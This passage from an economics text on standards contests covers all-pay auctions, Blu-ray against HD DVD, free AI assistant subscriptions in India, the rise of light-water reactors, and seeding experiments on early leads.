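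In general, if winning is worth *v*₁ to the stronger side and a smaller amount, *v*₂, to the weaker side, the weaker side spends nothing with probability 1 − *v*₂/*v*₁. The stronger side wins with probability 1 − *v*₂/(2*v*₁).

| Stronger side's prize (weaker side's is 100) | Stronger side wins | Its average spending | Its average profit | Weaker side's average spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
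| 200 | 75% | 50 | 100 | 25 |
| 500 | 90% | 50 | 400 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 50 | 900 | 5 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 50 | 4,900 | 1 |

The stronger side spends 50 on average in every row, because it only has to beat what its rival might spend. A larger prize improves its odds because the rival stays out more often. The weaker side breaks even on average whatever it does, so it can compete occasionally without an expected loss. When its prize is half as large as the stronger side's, it still wins one contest in four.

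This is much less predictable than Katz and Shapiro's contest with two owners, where B's owner also had a prize worth twice its rival's but won for certain. In their model, a firm pays a discount only to buyers who accept it, so the losing bidder spends nothing and each owner can safely offer its lowest price. Here, both owners lose the money they spend whether or not they win, so if one owner's budget is predictable, its rival can spend slightly more. In Arthur's market the randomness came from the order in which adopters arrived, but here it comes from the owners, who plan well enough to keep their budgets unpredictable.

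The model also covers a better planner. Baye and colleagues point out that a larger *v* can stand for greater ability, since a bidder who needs half as much effort for the same result behaves like one whose prize is twice as large. So an owner that gets twice as much adoption from each dollar as an otherwise equal rival wins 75 percent of the time. To win 95 percent of the time, it would have to get ten times as much as the rival.

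A contest between standards resembles the auction because both sides pay for factories, development and launch campaigns before anyone knows who will win. But rivals can usually see and respond to some of each other's spending, and the bigger spender sometimes loses. In a version of the model that lets the bigger spender lose, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. The stronger side then wins with probability *v*₁/(*v*₁ + *v*₂), which is 67 percent if its prize is twice as large as its rival's and 91 percent if it is ten times as large. Neither side has to randomise its spending, but the stronger one is still not certain to win.

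### Two discs that did the same job

The contest to replace the DVD comes fairly close to an all-pay auction. Sony led the companies behind Blu-ray, while Toshiba and NEC developed HD DVD with the approval of the DVD Forum, the DVD industry body. Christ and Slowak (2009), in *Why Blu-ray vs. HD-DVD is not VHS vs. Betamax*, find little reason for a viewer to prefer either format. A two-layer disc held 50 gigabytes in Blu-ray and 30 in HD DVD, but either was enough for a feature film at the same resolution.

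The differences mattered more to the companies making and selling the discs. HD DVDs were cheaper to manufacture because they had the same protective layer as ordinary DVDs. Blu-ray had extra copy protection and let studios restrict a disc to one region. Some studios released early films only on Blu-ray because HD DVD had no such restriction.

Most buyers waited because a player for the losing format would soon have no new films, and neither format's picture quality was good enough to justify that risk. Christ and Slowak date the main contest from the third quarter of 2006 to the first quarter of 2008.

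Sony's largest investment was the PlayStation 3, which went on sale in Japan and the United States in November 2006 with a Blu-ray drive in every console. The research firm iSuppli estimated at the time that the $599 version cost about $840 to make. Sony's games division made an operating loss of about ¥232 billion (roughly $2 billion) in the financial year to March 2007. The company attributed the loss mainly to selling the console below cost. Only part of the loss was the cost of promoting Blu-ray, because Sony had sold earlier consoles cheaply too and expected to earn money back from games.

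Those games made Sony's subsidy more efficient than a subsidy for a machine that only played films. In the auction's terms, Sony had greater ability as well as a large prize. Every PlayStation 3 buyer got a Blu-ray player, whether or not they cared about films. Microsoft supported HD DVD but sold the Xbox 360's HD DVD drive as a separate $199 accessory, so only people who wanted the films bought one. But the Blu-ray drive made the PlayStation 3 expensive, and Nintendo's much cheaper Wii outsold it.

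Toshiba competed on price. Its first HD DVD player cost $499 in the United States in spring 2006, and by November 2007 Walmart was briefly selling an older model for less than $100. That price was low enough to attract some buyers who would otherwise have waited, but a player was still a poor purchase without HD DVD films.

Both sides therefore needed the studios. In August 2007 Paramount and DreamWorks Animation, which had been releasing films in both formats, chose HD DVD alone. Paramount said publicly that one reason was the format's lower cost to consumers. The New York Times, citing unnamed executives, reported that the two companies would together receive about $150 million in incentives.

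The deal helped HD DVD mainly by taking films away from Blu-ray. Based on 2007 home video spending, the studios releasing on Blu-ray would have had about 79 percent of the market with Paramount and 66 percent without it.

### Warner decides

Warner Bros., the largest studio in home video, still released films in both formats. Christ and Slowak's figures show how much depended on it:

| Warner's choice | Market share of studios releasing on Blu-ray | Market share of studios releasing on HD DVD |
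|---|---|---|
| Both formats, as in 2007 | 66.0% | 42.9% |
| Blu-ray only | 66.0% | 24.1% |
| HD DVD only | 47.2% | 42.9% |

In the first week of January 2008, Warner announced that it would release only on Blu-ray. That left HD DVD with about a quarter of the market's films, but with Warner it would have been close to level with Blu-ray.

Fortt (2008), in *Warner*, reports how Kevin Tsujihara, the head of Warner's home entertainment business, explained the decision a few days later. Warner's research had found that people with new high-definition televisions were so worried about choosing the wrong format that they bought fewer films of any kind, including ordinary DVDs. The industry's DVD sales had fallen by 2 percent or slightly more in 2007, after a record summer in cinemas. Warner chose Blu-ray because its films were outselling those on HD DVD two to one.

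Tsujihara mentions no payment from either side, and his stated motive is plausible without one. Americans spent about $22.9 billion on home video in 2007, and Warner's share was 18.8 percent, or $4.3 billion. A 2 percent fall would have cut spending on Warner's films by about $86 million a year. Warner therefore had a strong financial reason to end the contest, and the quickest way to do so was to join the side already ahead.

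The contest ended quickly. According to Chicago Booth, HD DVD players became almost worthless as studios withdrew from the format. Toshiba cut its prices again in January and abandoned HD DVD on 19 February 2008. By then it had sold roughly a million players and drives worldwide, including those for the Xbox, while Sony had shipped about ten million PlayStation 3 consoles. Blu-ray's lead was smaller in films than in machines because many people used the console only for games.

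Arthur's market, where a technology locks in once its lead exceeds 20, helps to explain why one company could have so much influence. Suppose a single buyer wants 25 machines at once. If neither technology leads by 5 or more, whichever one the buyer chooses locks in immediately.

A large undecided party also makes a small edge less useful. Winning 55 percent of individual customers can make an owner a heavy favourite, but if one buyer decides everything, an owner with a 55 percent chance of persuading that buyer has only a 55 percent chance of winning. Predicting the outcome then also requires a good understanding of that company's interests, which an owner negotiating with it may be able to judge more easily than an outsider.

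Outsiders predicted this case badly. Christ and Slowak call Warner's announcement "an absolute surprise" for HD DVD's supporters, consumers and observers, although Blu-ray was ahead in disc sales and had more studios. Blu-ray's chances were better than even at that point, but one meeting at Warner could still have made the two sides almost equal.

### How much Sony's early lead mattered

Christ and Slowak argue that the studios decided the contest. They find that each format's share of American disc sales moved with the market share of the studios supporting it, and conclude that sales followed the studios' decisions. The number of new films on each format also showed no clear Blu-ray victory before Warner's announcement.

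But sales and studio support would also move together if the studios were following sales, and Tsujihara said that Warner did. Influence probably ran in both directions, as it usually does with indirect network effects. The consoles let more people play Blu-ray films, their purchases gave Warner a reason to choose Blu-ray, and Warner's films then made the format a safe choice for everyone else. On this reading, Sony did buy an early lead that helped it win, but the lead was not yet large enough to sustain itself and helped by persuading Warner.

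Sony also owned a film studio, which it had not during the Betamax contest. Excluding Warner, the studios that released only on Blu-ray had 47.2 percent of the market and those that released only on HD DVD had 24.1 percent. Sony's own films made up 13.5 points of that 23-point lead. Sony therefore began with support it didn't have to win from anyone, while a rival with equally good foresight but no studio would have had to pay for it.

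### A prize that was already shrinking

When Blu-ray won, it was still unclear how much the disc market would be worth. In the same conversation about Warner's decision, Tsujihara said that some of the industry's growth would come from digital distribution. By 2009, Christ and Slowak were citing press predictions that downloads would challenge Blu-ray. American spending on home video fell from $22.9 billion in 2007 to $21.7 billion in 2008, although a recession had also begun.

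Blu-ray beat HD DVD, but streaming eventually took much of the market they had fought over, and most of the growth in watching films at home went to services that needed no disc. The Digital Entertainment Group, an American industry body, put disc purchases in 2016 at about $5.5 billion and streaming subscriptions at about $6.2 billion.

When both sides in the auction overestimate the prize by the same proportion, their odds of winning stay the same but their profits fall. Suppose they bid as if winning were worth 200 and 100, but it turns out to be worth 100 and 50. The stronger side still wins 75 percent of the time, because the odds depend on what the two sides believed when they bid. But its average profit falls from 100 to 25, and the weaker side loses 12.5 on average instead of breaking even as it expected. It is hard to say whether Blu-ray made money for Sony overall, since the console's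 early losses paid for a games business as well as a disc format.

### Free assistants in India

Companies that sell AI assistants have recently made similar offers on a very large scale in India. In July 2025 the telephone company Airtel began offering its customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, the paid version of an AI search service. exchange4media's *Perplexity AI tops app store following Airtel deal, ousts ChatGPT* (2025) gives the normal price as ₹17,000 a year, or about $200. In October, Google and Reliance Jio, Airtel's rival, announced 18 free months of Google AI Pro. Bordoloi's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft* (2025) reports the offer's value as ₹35,100. OpenAI's free year of ChatGPT Go, a subscription cheaper than its main paid plan, began on 4 November 2025. It renews at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026).

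| Offer | Free period | Usual price per month | First free periods end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Pro with Airtel | 12 months | about ₹1,400 | July 2026 |
| ChatGPT Go | 12 months | ₹399 | November 2026 |
| Google AI Pro with Jio | 18 months | ₹1,950 | about April 2027 |

These prices are a poor measure of what the companies spent, because many people who accept a free subscription hardly use it and would never have paid the full price.

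Evidence on what happened afterward is thin, and nearly all of it concerns Perplexity. The best figures come from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, as reported in CFi.CN's *Perplexity印度免费AI一年后收入不降反升60%* (2026). About 360 million Airtel customers could take the offer. Indians downloaded Perplexity 56 million times during the seven-month sign-up period, which ended in January 2026, and its monthly users rose from a peak of 2.6 million before the offer to 22 million. In July, Perplexity still had about 14 million monthly users, and its revenue from app purchases and subscriptions in India had risen by about 60 percent since the promotion.

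Most of the 14 million users who stayed, out of 22 million, had probably not yet faced a bill. Someone who signed up in January 2026 had a free subscription until January 2027. CFi.CN also notes that readers cannot tell from the revenue figures how many people chose to pay and how many forgot to cancel. Perplexity had started asking Airtel users for a payment card. An analyst quoted by Business Today (2026) saw this as a way to identify serious customers, but it would also lead to some renewals by people who forgot to cancel.

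The other two offers have barely been tested. The first ChatGPT Go users reached their renewal date only in November 2026, and no figures on how many stayed have appeared. *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that some users who tried to cancel, after complaining about the price and naming Google's Gemini as their alternative, were offered three months at ₹99 each. OpenAI can also recover its money through advertisements, which it announced in August for Indian users of its free and Go versions (Prokerala, *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*). Jio closed its Google offer to new users in November (Chouhan, 2026, *Jio Discontinues Free Google AI Pro Subscription for New Users*), but existing users keep their free months.

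### Whether assistants have increasing returns

A free year can start a self-reinforcing lead only if assistants have increasing returns, and it's not obvious that they do. A person who asks an assistant for help with a letter gains little when a neighbour uses the same one, and can easily keep two or three on a phone, often for free.

Perplexity's downloads are a rough test of whether a larger user base attracts more users. They averaged 8 million a month during the promotion and fell by more than 90 percent when it closed, which means fewer than 800,000 a month if the fall is measured from that average. BusinessGhana's *Perplexity sees India as a shortcut in its race against OpenAI* gives 2.8 million downloads for the second quarter of 2025, before the offer, or about 930,000 a month. So a user base several times larger apparently brought in no more newcomers than before. Some people who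 would have downloaded the app in 2026 may already have done so during the promotion, but a strong network effect should still have been visible.

In the second quarter of 2025, Indians downloaded ChatGPT 46.7 million times, almost 17 times as often as Perplexity, yet Perplexity overtook it on Apple's Indian app store within days of the Airtel offer. Business Today's *ChatGPT’s dominance is fading* (2026) reported in June that ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly users worldwide but that its global market share had fallen below 50 percent. In Arthur's model, a leader that far ahead would gain share.

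Weaker forms of increasing returns may still exist. A larger company can spread the cost of developing a model over more users, and it may learn from how they use it. An assistant that remembers someone's work is also harder to leave, but this personal switching cost only keeps existing customers and doesn't attract new ones. A provider in India could profit well from such switching costs and still leave many customers for its rivals. The all-pay auction would then be the wrong model for these offers, because several companies could win a prize.

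## Light-water reactors: a subsidised winner chosen before the alternatives were known

In the 1950s, nobody knew which kind of nuclear reactor would make the cheapest electricity, whereas the companies behind Blu-ray and HD DVD knew what both discs could do. Engineers had proposed cooling the core with ordinary water (called light water), heavy water, gas, liquid sodium or an organic liquid. Light water won almost everywhere. The economist Robin Cowan argued in a 1990 study that it won because of an early lead, although other designs were thought to be better. In a case like this, a sponsor may back the wrong technology and still win, a problem that the contests over discs and consoles mostly avoided.

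### A head start from submarines

The first big customer for light-water reactors was the US Navy, which wanted a compact, reliable reactor for submarines and had little reason to care about the price of electricity. The Navy's prototype in Idaho started up in 1953, and the submarine *Nautilus* went to sea in 1955. The Navy tried a sodium-cooled reactor in a second submarine, but replaced it with a light-water one after leaks. Di Nucci, in *From Military to Early Civilian Applications*, attributes light water's early success to this military work and the close ties between industry and government.

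The civilian programme adopted the design because the government was in a hurry. President Eisenhower had promised the world peaceful uses of the atom in 1953, and Britain and the Soviet Union were building power reactors of their own. Westinghouse was already designing a light-water reactor for an aircraft carrier. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, turned that project into the power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957. In *Lessons from Early Experience in Reactor Development*, Allen (1976) concludes from this period that using advanced technology for national prestige inevitably distorts it.

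Public money supported the whole effort. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the US Department of Energy, puts the AEC's spending on civilian power reactor research between 1954 and 1972 at $12.7 billion in 2010 prices. Congress also capped the damages a plant's owner would have to pay after an accident. General Electric (GE) and Westinghouse had both told Congress they were unwilling to sell commercial reactors without such protection.

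Nuclear Engineering International notes that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, and Britain and France spent 15 years promoting a gas-graphite design. From 1958 the United States offered loans and fuel guarantees to European utilities that built American designs. France sold its last gas-graphite plant, to Spain, in 1967 and switched to light water in 1969. According to a history by Bupp and Derian quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, only Canada's heavy-water reactor remained a potential competitor by the end of 1975.

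### Reactors at a fixed price

At the start of the 1960s, light-water reactors worked but cost too much. Larger plants promised cheaper power, but utilities did not want to risk building them, and orders stopped. Two plants went ahead with government help at about $180 per kilowatt of capacity, while coal plants cost $110 to $160. In December 1963, GE agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for $132 per kilowatt without a subsidy from the AEC. The contract was *turnkey*, meaning that GE would design and build the whole plant for a fixed price and hand it over ready to run. Westinghouse matched the offer.

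Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, count 13 turnkey plants between December 1962 and mid-1966. Gillespie and colleagues count 14 because they include a contract with a capped rather than fixed price. Montgomery and Quirk estimate that GE lost about $608 million on its seven plants and Westinghouse $471 million on its six. Customers paid $1.25 billion, about 54% of the estimated $2.33 billion it cost to build the plants. Montgomery and Quirk consider the loss figures educated guesses at best, but letters from executives of the two companies also suggest a combined loss of about $1 billion.

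GE stopped offering turnkey plants to American utilities in June 1966, and Westinghouse effectively stopped at about the same time. Utilities still ordered another 44 reactors over the next year and a half, although they now bore the risk of higher costs themselves.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 7 | 0 |
| 1966 | 21 | 0 |
| 1967 | 31 | 0 |
| 1969 | 8 | 0 |
| 1973 | 37 | 5 |
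| 1975 | 4 | 6 |
| 1976 | 3 | 10 |

This looks like very successful penetration pricing. The sponsors sold below cost for less than four years, and demand kept growing after they stopped. GE and Westinghouse reactors still made up about 80 percent of American nuclear capacity in 2016. Smaller manufacturers could not afford similar losses, although two of them later sold plants based on Westinghouse's design.

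The boom had other causes besides the subsidy. Montgomery and Quirk point out that the cost of building coal plants was rising by 15 percent or more a year and that utilities wanted to depend less on fossil fuels. Regulators also let utilities earn a return on their capital investment, which made an expensive plant with cheap fuel attractive. By then, progress at the first large plants had reassured utilities that the technology worked. On this account, the turnkey plants were demonstration projects, and the industry went back to its usual contracts once they had convinced buyers.

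### What GE and Westinghouse expected

Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* describes the turnkey plants as loss leaders on which GE accepted possible overruns. In its annual report issued in 1967, GE blamed weaker earnings on "earlier commitments made to win customer acceptance" of nuclear power. But the company had probably planned a much smaller loss. In one version of the history that Montgomery and Quirk discuss, GE's engineers expected to lose money on Oyster Creek and to break even if they built two more like it, because they would learn from each plant how to build the next one more cheaply.

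Westinghouse blamed its overruns mainly on labour costs, which rose by about 5 percent a year before 1967 and 30 percent a year afterwards, and on lower productivity, licensing costs and the environmental movement. Montgomery and Quirk find no evidence that either company knew about these trends earlier than its customers did. The companies therefore seem to have planned a modest subsidy that became very large because of unexpected costs.

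The utilities made the same mistake. In January 1968 they expected the reactors they had ordered the year before to cost an average of $148 per kilowatt. By April 1976 the estimate for the same group was $539. Gillespie and colleagues find that average construction costs, after inflation, rose by 440 percent between plants started in 1966–67 and those started in 1974–75. Larger reactors, which were supposed to be cheaper per kilowatt, took so much longer to build that they cost more.

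American reactors became more expensive as utilities ordered more of them, which fits poorly with Arthur's model of increasing returns, where adoption makes a technology better. Part of the cost increase came from tighter safety and environmental rules, so construction firms may have been learning even as costs rose. Utilities' confidence clearly did grow with each order. They had ordered 70 gigawatts of light-water capacity before the first full-scale commercial plants began operating, so their confidence rested on other utilities' orders and the manufacturers' prices, with almost no evidence about what the plants cost to build or run.

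It is harder to say whether the subsidy paid off. American utilities ordered 222 gigawatts in the twelve years after Oyster Creek. A loss of $1.08 billion spread over all that capacity comes to about $5 per kilowatt, which the manufacturers could easily have recovered. But utilities cancelled about half of these plants, and other manufacturers built some of the rest. Between 1975 and 2000 utilities ordered only nine more plants and cancelled them all. By 1984 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) described nuclear power as an option that no electric utility would seriously consider.

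### Whether the best design won

Cowan's account depends on light water being worse than something else. The strongest evidence against this is that the AEC did build other designs, and most of them failed. It tested reactor types in small experiments and then in demonstration plants that it ran with utilities:

| Type | Demonstration plant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Light water | Dresden, Yankee Rowe | Operated successfully |
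| Light water with extra heating of the steam | Pathfinder | Never entered commercial operation |
| Sodium and graphite | Hallam | Equipment failures; AEC dropped the design in 1964 |
| Organic liquid | Piqua | Started two years late; AEC ended support in 1963 |
| Sodium-cooled breeder | Fermi 1 | Core meltdown in 1966 |
| Heavy water | Carolinas-Virginia Tube Reactor | Delays and operating problems |

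Gillespie and colleagues conclude that light water was the most economical and reliable type in these tests, and that the AEC had ruled out some reactor types before commercial competition began. If so, GE's low prices helped light water beat coal more than they helped it beat other reactors. France's switch to light water also suggests this, since France switched even though it had gas-graphite plants running and an industry to defend.

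But the tests were unequal. Gillespie and colleagues' list of American experimental reactors up to the end of 1962 includes nine that used light water, one that used sodium and graphite, and one that used an organic liquid. Pathfinder's failure did not discredit light water because other light-water plants were working. When Hallam failed, there was no second sodium-graphite plant to show whether the fault lay in the design or only in that plant. By the time France changed its mind, American utilities had ordered dozens of light-water plants, partly because of the turnkey prices.

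Choosing light water in 1963 was reasonable given these results. It is much less clear that light water would have been the best design if the others had received as much work, and the later performance of light-water plants cannot settle that question. Canada's heavy-water reactors show that at least one alternative could work commercially.

### Why a good planner stops testing

Cowan modelled this problem in 1991, with technologies whose merits nobody knows at the start. As Liebowitz and Margolis summarise it, each trial improves a technology and reduces uncertainty about how good it is. Both effects favour whatever people have already tried, so the worse technology can win.

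An older result shows that the second effect is enough by itself. In the two-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces two slot machines with unknown odds and can learn about a machine only by playing it. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied this problem to a shop that does not know which of two prices would earn more. Even if the shop experiments optimally, it may settle on the worse price for ever. Two identical shops can therefore end up with different prices.

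A small example with invented numbers shows why. A planner builds one reactor at a time. An established design earns 4 per plant. A new design is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, half of its plants work and each working plant earns 12, so the average is 6 per plant. If it is bad, none do. The planner's discount factor is 0.9 per plant.

Each trial of the new design gives up the 4 that the established one would have earned. A success earns 12 and proves that the new design is good, so the planner can earn an extra 2 on every later plant. Those extra earnings are worth 18 today, which makes a success worth 30 in total.

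The first trial has a one-in-four chance of success, so its expected value is 7.5 and the planner goes ahead. If it fails, the chance that the design is good falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and a second trial is worth 5. If that fails too, the chance falls to 1/5, and a third trial would be worth 3, which is less than it costs. The planner then goes back to the established design and gets no more evidence about the new one.

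A good design fails twice in a row one time in four. The planner has made no mistake, but still has a one-in-eight chance of ending up with the worse design. Patience lowers the risk without removing it:

| Discount factor | Failures before the planner gives up | Chance of abandoning a good design | Overall chance of keeping the worse design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.99 | 5 | 3.1% | 1.6% |
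| 0.999 | 8 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

A discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of only about 2 percent a year if each plant takes five years to build and the planner waits for the result before building the next. A larger market has the same effect as patience because it makes a success worth more.

A utility that will build only one plant does not test the new design, because it expects to earn 3 from that design and 4 from the established one, and the knowledge from a trial would mostly benefit other utilities. Liebowitz and Margolis note that Cowan's planner counts these benefits and so might avoid some of the bad outcomes that separate buyers would reach.

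If designs also improve with use, the new design is at a greater disadvantage. Suppose the Navy's work has already raised the established design's earnings from 4 to 5.5. The new design, if good, would improve by the same amount, from 6 to 7.5, but only after twenty plants. A success is now worth about 18.3 because most of the gain comes late. The first trial therefore has an expected value of about 4.6 but costs 5.5, so the planner never builds one, even though there is an even chance that the new design would eventually earn 2 more per plant than the established one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the planner would still test it.

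Users' skills add to a technology's head start. *The Bayesian Foundations of Learning by Doing* (1994) models someone who becomes more expert with a technology by using it and loses part of that expertise when switching to another. Practice with any one technology yields limited gains, so output can keep growing only if the person repeatedly switches to better ones. Engineers who had spent ten years on light-water reactors would have lost some of their expertise by switching to another design, even one with more room to improve.

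A seller can also keep selling without learning. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, study a seller who knows that one of two descriptions of demand is correct but not which. If both descriptions predict the same sales at the price that currently looks best, a seller who always charges that price will never find out which is right. Reactor buyers were in a similar position after 1966, because they learned nothing about sodium-cooled or gas-cooled reactors from each new light-water order.

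### Choosing a winner without knowing which to choose

A sponsor has less reason than Cowan's planner to test the alternatives. GE could expect to profit from light water's success, but a good result for the sodium-graphite reactor would have helped a competitor. Buying an early lead also leaves less time for anyone to learn about the alternatives. Puffert credits Paul David with the point that lock-in can happen before people know what each path is worth. The turnkey programme made this more likely by filling the manufacturers' order books years before the first plants were finished. The historian Wise (2024), in *The Old GE, 1886-1986*, sees the programme as a symbol of GE's impatience in the 1960s.

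If light water was the worse design, this was probably what Liebowitz and Margolis call second-degree path dependence, a bad outcome that nobody could have recognised at the time. Better reasoning from the same facts would not have revealed how a mature sodium or gas reactor would perform. Someone would have had to build more of them, because the obstacle was a lack of trials and not the chaos that limits weather forecasts. Allen recommends spreading development over several projects. The AEC did so for a while, but it concentrated on light water after the second round of demonstration plants went badly. A planner in the example above does the same after two failures.

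In late 1963, a well-informed observer could have predicted with some confidence that light water would become the standard American reactor. It had working plants, government support and two rich sponsors, GE and Westinghouse, that were willing to lose money on it. The two companies were able to determine which reactor won, but neither they nor the observer could have known whether it was the best one to build or whether winning would be worth much. RAND's *Development and Commercialization of the Light Water Reactor, 1946-1976* still described its commercial success as uncertain, because its future had come to depend mainly on events that nobody had foreseen at the start.

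GE could have reduced its risk by waiting to see what Oyster Creek cost before selling more plants at a fixed price. But Oyster Creek did not begin commercial operation until the end of 1969, and by then Westinghouse would probably have taken most of the orders.

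## Experiments that plant an early lead

GE and Westinghouse cut their prices just as coal plants were becoming more expensive, so nobody can say how many reactor orders the price cuts alone brought in. Researchers can answer that kind of question with an experiment that gives randomly chosen items an early push, called *seeding*. If the seeded items later do better than the others, the push is the likely reason, because the two groups start out alike on average. Most of these experiments measure how much seeding raises the average result. A sponsor also needs to know how likely a single item is to win, which can sometimes be estimated roughly from the published figures.

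### Donations, ratings, awards and signatures

In 2014 the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues published four seeding trials on real websites. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes the designs. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the team chose 200 new projects that had no donations and gave money to 100 of them. On Epinions, which paid reviewers according to how helpful readers found their reviews, the team rated some of 305 new reviews "very helpful". On Wikipedia, it gave an award to some of 521 very productive editors. On Change.org, it added a dozen signatures to 100 of 200 new petitions.

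The success rates below come from University College London's *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014). The last two columns are calculated from those rates and show the chance that only one item succeeds when one seeded and one unseeded item are picked at random.

| Site and later success | Unseeded | Seeded | Only the seeded one succeeds | Only the unseeded one succeeds |
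|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter: another donation | 39% | 70% | 43% | 12% |
| Epinions: "very helpful" after two weeks | 77% | 90% | 21% | 8% |
| Wikipedia: another award within five months | 31% | 40% | 28% | 19% |
| Change.org: another signature | 52% | 66% | 32% | 18% |

Seeding clearly helped, most of all on Kickstarter. But even there, a seeded and an unseeded project would have the same result 46 percent of the time, and the unseeded one would sometimes do better. Receiving one more donation is also a weak measure of success, since winning on Kickstarter means reaching the funding goal. A later article, *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt 2019), reports that the planted donations had no detectable effect on how many projects reached that goal.

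The team also tested whether a larger initial push has a larger effect. It gave some projects one donation worth 1 percent of their goal and others four such donations from separate donors. Later donors gave to 32 percent of projects with no planted donation, 74 percent of those with one and 87 percent of those with four. The difference between one and four could easily be chance. By van de Rijt's figures, projects with four planted donations collected 8.16 times as many later donations as unseeded projects, and 1.91 times as many as projects with one. The first planted donation therefore added about 3.3 times what an unseeded project collected, and the next three added an average of about 1.3 times each. On Epinions, reviews with four planted ratings later collected slightly fewer ratings than reviews with one.

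A lead grows by itself only if each supporter brings in at least one more. In the first Kickstarter trial, one planted donation raised the average number of later donations from 1.11 to 2.49, a gain of 1.38. If every donation attracts *r* further donations, the total gain is *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + ..., or *r*/(1 − *r*). A gain of 1.38 means that *r* is about 0.58, which is a strong effect, but the chain of donations still dies out because *r* is below 1.

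The effect was much weaker for petitions. The dozen planted signatures raised the average number of later ones only from 1.74 to 2.32, and the difference was not statistically significant. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, tried again with 400 petitions of their own, all asking American states to tax the rich. They gave each petition 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from real supporters. Leaving out people who signed several of the petitions, the average numbers of later signatures were 0.47, 0.51, 0.62 and 0.81. Planting more signatures did bring more support, but it took about 150 to gain one extra later signature. The number planted explains only about 2 percent of the variation between petitions, so it hardly helps predict which petition will do best.

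The planted signatures were too few to put a petition on the site's list of popular petitions, so the trial measured only the effect of seeing a higher signature count. Van de Rijt and colleagues expect a stronger effect where popularity also makes a petition more visible, or where the earlier signers are friends of the person deciding whether to sign.

In an earlier Wikipedia trial, reported in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production* (Restivo and van de Rijt, 2012), an award raised editors' productivity by 60 percent and made them six times more likely to receive further awards. Some of those later awards must have resulted from the extra work that the first one prompted. In the 2014 trial, an award made another only about 1.3 times as likely.

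### A single false vote

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested the effect of a single vote, the smallest possible push. They worked with a news site where readers voted comments up or down. They gave some new comments a false up-vote, gave others a false down-vote and left the rest alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*.

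The first person to see a comment with a false up-vote was 32 percent more likely to vote it up, and false up-votes raised final scores by 25 percent (Taylor 2013, "Social Influence Bias," *Science*). False down-votes had no lasting effect on average, because some readers copied them and others corrected them. Readers did not correct the false up-votes in the same way.

A sponsor who wanted to use this effect would need to know where it works. *Meta*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong about its voting system, quotes researchers' finding that false up-votes attracted more up-votes in politics, culture and society, and business. They detected no such effect in economics, IT, general news or "fun". The site they studied did not sort comments by popularity, so a false vote could not also move a comment higher on the page.

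The trial used only one size of push, so it does not show whether ten false votes would have ten times the effect. It also did not test good comments against bad ones. Even if a false vote raises the average score by 25 percent, it may give very little control over which comment comes first. If a typical comment ended with a score of 2, the false vote would add half a point, and a comment that would have reached 10 without help would still finish far ahead.

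### Turning a music chart upside down

Songs allow a better test of whether quality wins in the end. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where 14,341 people could download unknown songs. Only some participants could see how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. Showing these counts made the hits bigger and harder to predict.

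In the next experiment, with 12,207 people, Salganik and Watts (2008, *Leading the Herd Astray*) let a chart of 48 songs develop and then reversed its order. They swapped the positions and download counts of the most and least popular songs, then those of the second and forty-seventh, and so on. For most songs the false popularity became partly real, because later visitors downloaded the promoted songs more than they otherwise would have.

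But most of the promoted songs lost ground. Van de Rijt reanalysed the data, using the choices of people who had seen no counts as the measure of quality. In 20 of the 24 swapped pairs, the better song had moved down, and in all 20 it then gained ground, however large the false lead was. The original number one started again from the bottom of the list in two copies of the market. Among the second half of participants, it got 75 downloads against 74 for the false number one in one copy, and 99 against 58 in the other. Some of the better songs had not caught up in total downloads when the experiment ended, so a few of the false leads might have lasted.

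In the 2006 experiments, songs' popularity also moved closer to their quality over time. In the first experiment, which listed songs in random order, the average correlation between popularity and quality rose from 0.63 in the first half of the downloads to 0.78 in the second. People choosing purely by taste would have produced about 0.79. In the second experiment, which listed songs by popularity, the correlation rose only from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 for choices based purely on taste. Ranking songs by popularity therefore seems to slow the correction.

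### How long a false lead lasts

None of these trials ran long enough to settle the question, so van de Rijt ran a longer one with 5,068 people. They made seven choices, each between two options such as wallpapers, songs or fictional election candidates. Among people who had no information about others' choices, 31 to 41 percent preferred the less popular option, A. Another group saw false counts in which A began with 100 to 138 votes and B with 7 to 9.

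About half of the first 100 people to see the false counts chose A. The next 100 chose it somewhat less often, and after that most people chose B. In all seven cases B eventually overtook A, even counting A's planted votes.

In van de Rijt's explanation, a false lead lasts only if the next person chooses the leader with a probability at least as high as its current share. Suppose 15 percent of people like A best, but 95 of the first 100 people chose it. If people weigh their own taste and the crowd's choices equally, the next person chooses A with a probability of 55 percent. That is still a majority but less than 95 percent, so A's share tends to fall, and later people see a slightly weaker signal.

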